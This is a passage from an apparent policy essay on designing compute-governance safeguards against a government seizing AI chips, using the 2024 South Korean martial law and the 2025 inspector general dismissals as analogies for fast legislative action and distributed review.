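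Slow review is less of a problem if outsiders can act without waiting for a verdict. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but 190 of its 300 members reached the chamber and voted unanimously, at about 1 a.m., to end martial law. Their vote led Yoon to lift it before dawn. The Constitutional Court's formal review, which removed him from office, took another four months.

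That response depended on circumstances that might not exist in a seizure of computing. Yoon announced what he was doing, millions of people understood it at once, and the constitution gave the legislature a specific power to end it. Few citizens would recognize the importance of a log entry showing that 40,000 chips had been disabled at midnight. Monitors would have to explain it quickly, and legislators would need a similar power to restore the chips by a vote, using a key the chips already accepted.

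Designers can also slow the seizure down. Chips that delay ordinary orders by 48 hours, or that keep running for 30 days after a license ends, give reviewers time before any harm occurs. Chips could also require a second signature, from a court, for emergency orders with log entries covering more than 10,000 chips. An official could get around this by splitting an order against 40,000 chips into four, but four emergency orders against one company in one night would be easy to spot. All of these delays would be a problem for a government facing a real attack, so the limits would have to be a compromise.

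Slow review can still affect a fast seizure because the officials who carry it out don't know who will be in power next month. If the plot fails, a permanent record will show which key signed each order and which officials approved it. Some officials may therefore refuse to sign, or delay until they see which side is winning. Many such delays could defeat a plot that has to finish in one night.

A government preparing a seizure could also remove the reviewers first, and slow courts make this easier. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight months later, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because the president could have given the notice and dismissed them again. If only one inspector general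 were entitled to open the case file on a chip shutdown, a president could block the review by dismissing that person. Giving separate copies to the court, the inspector and the opposition's senior legislators within 24 hours would allow the review to continue if one of them were dismissed.
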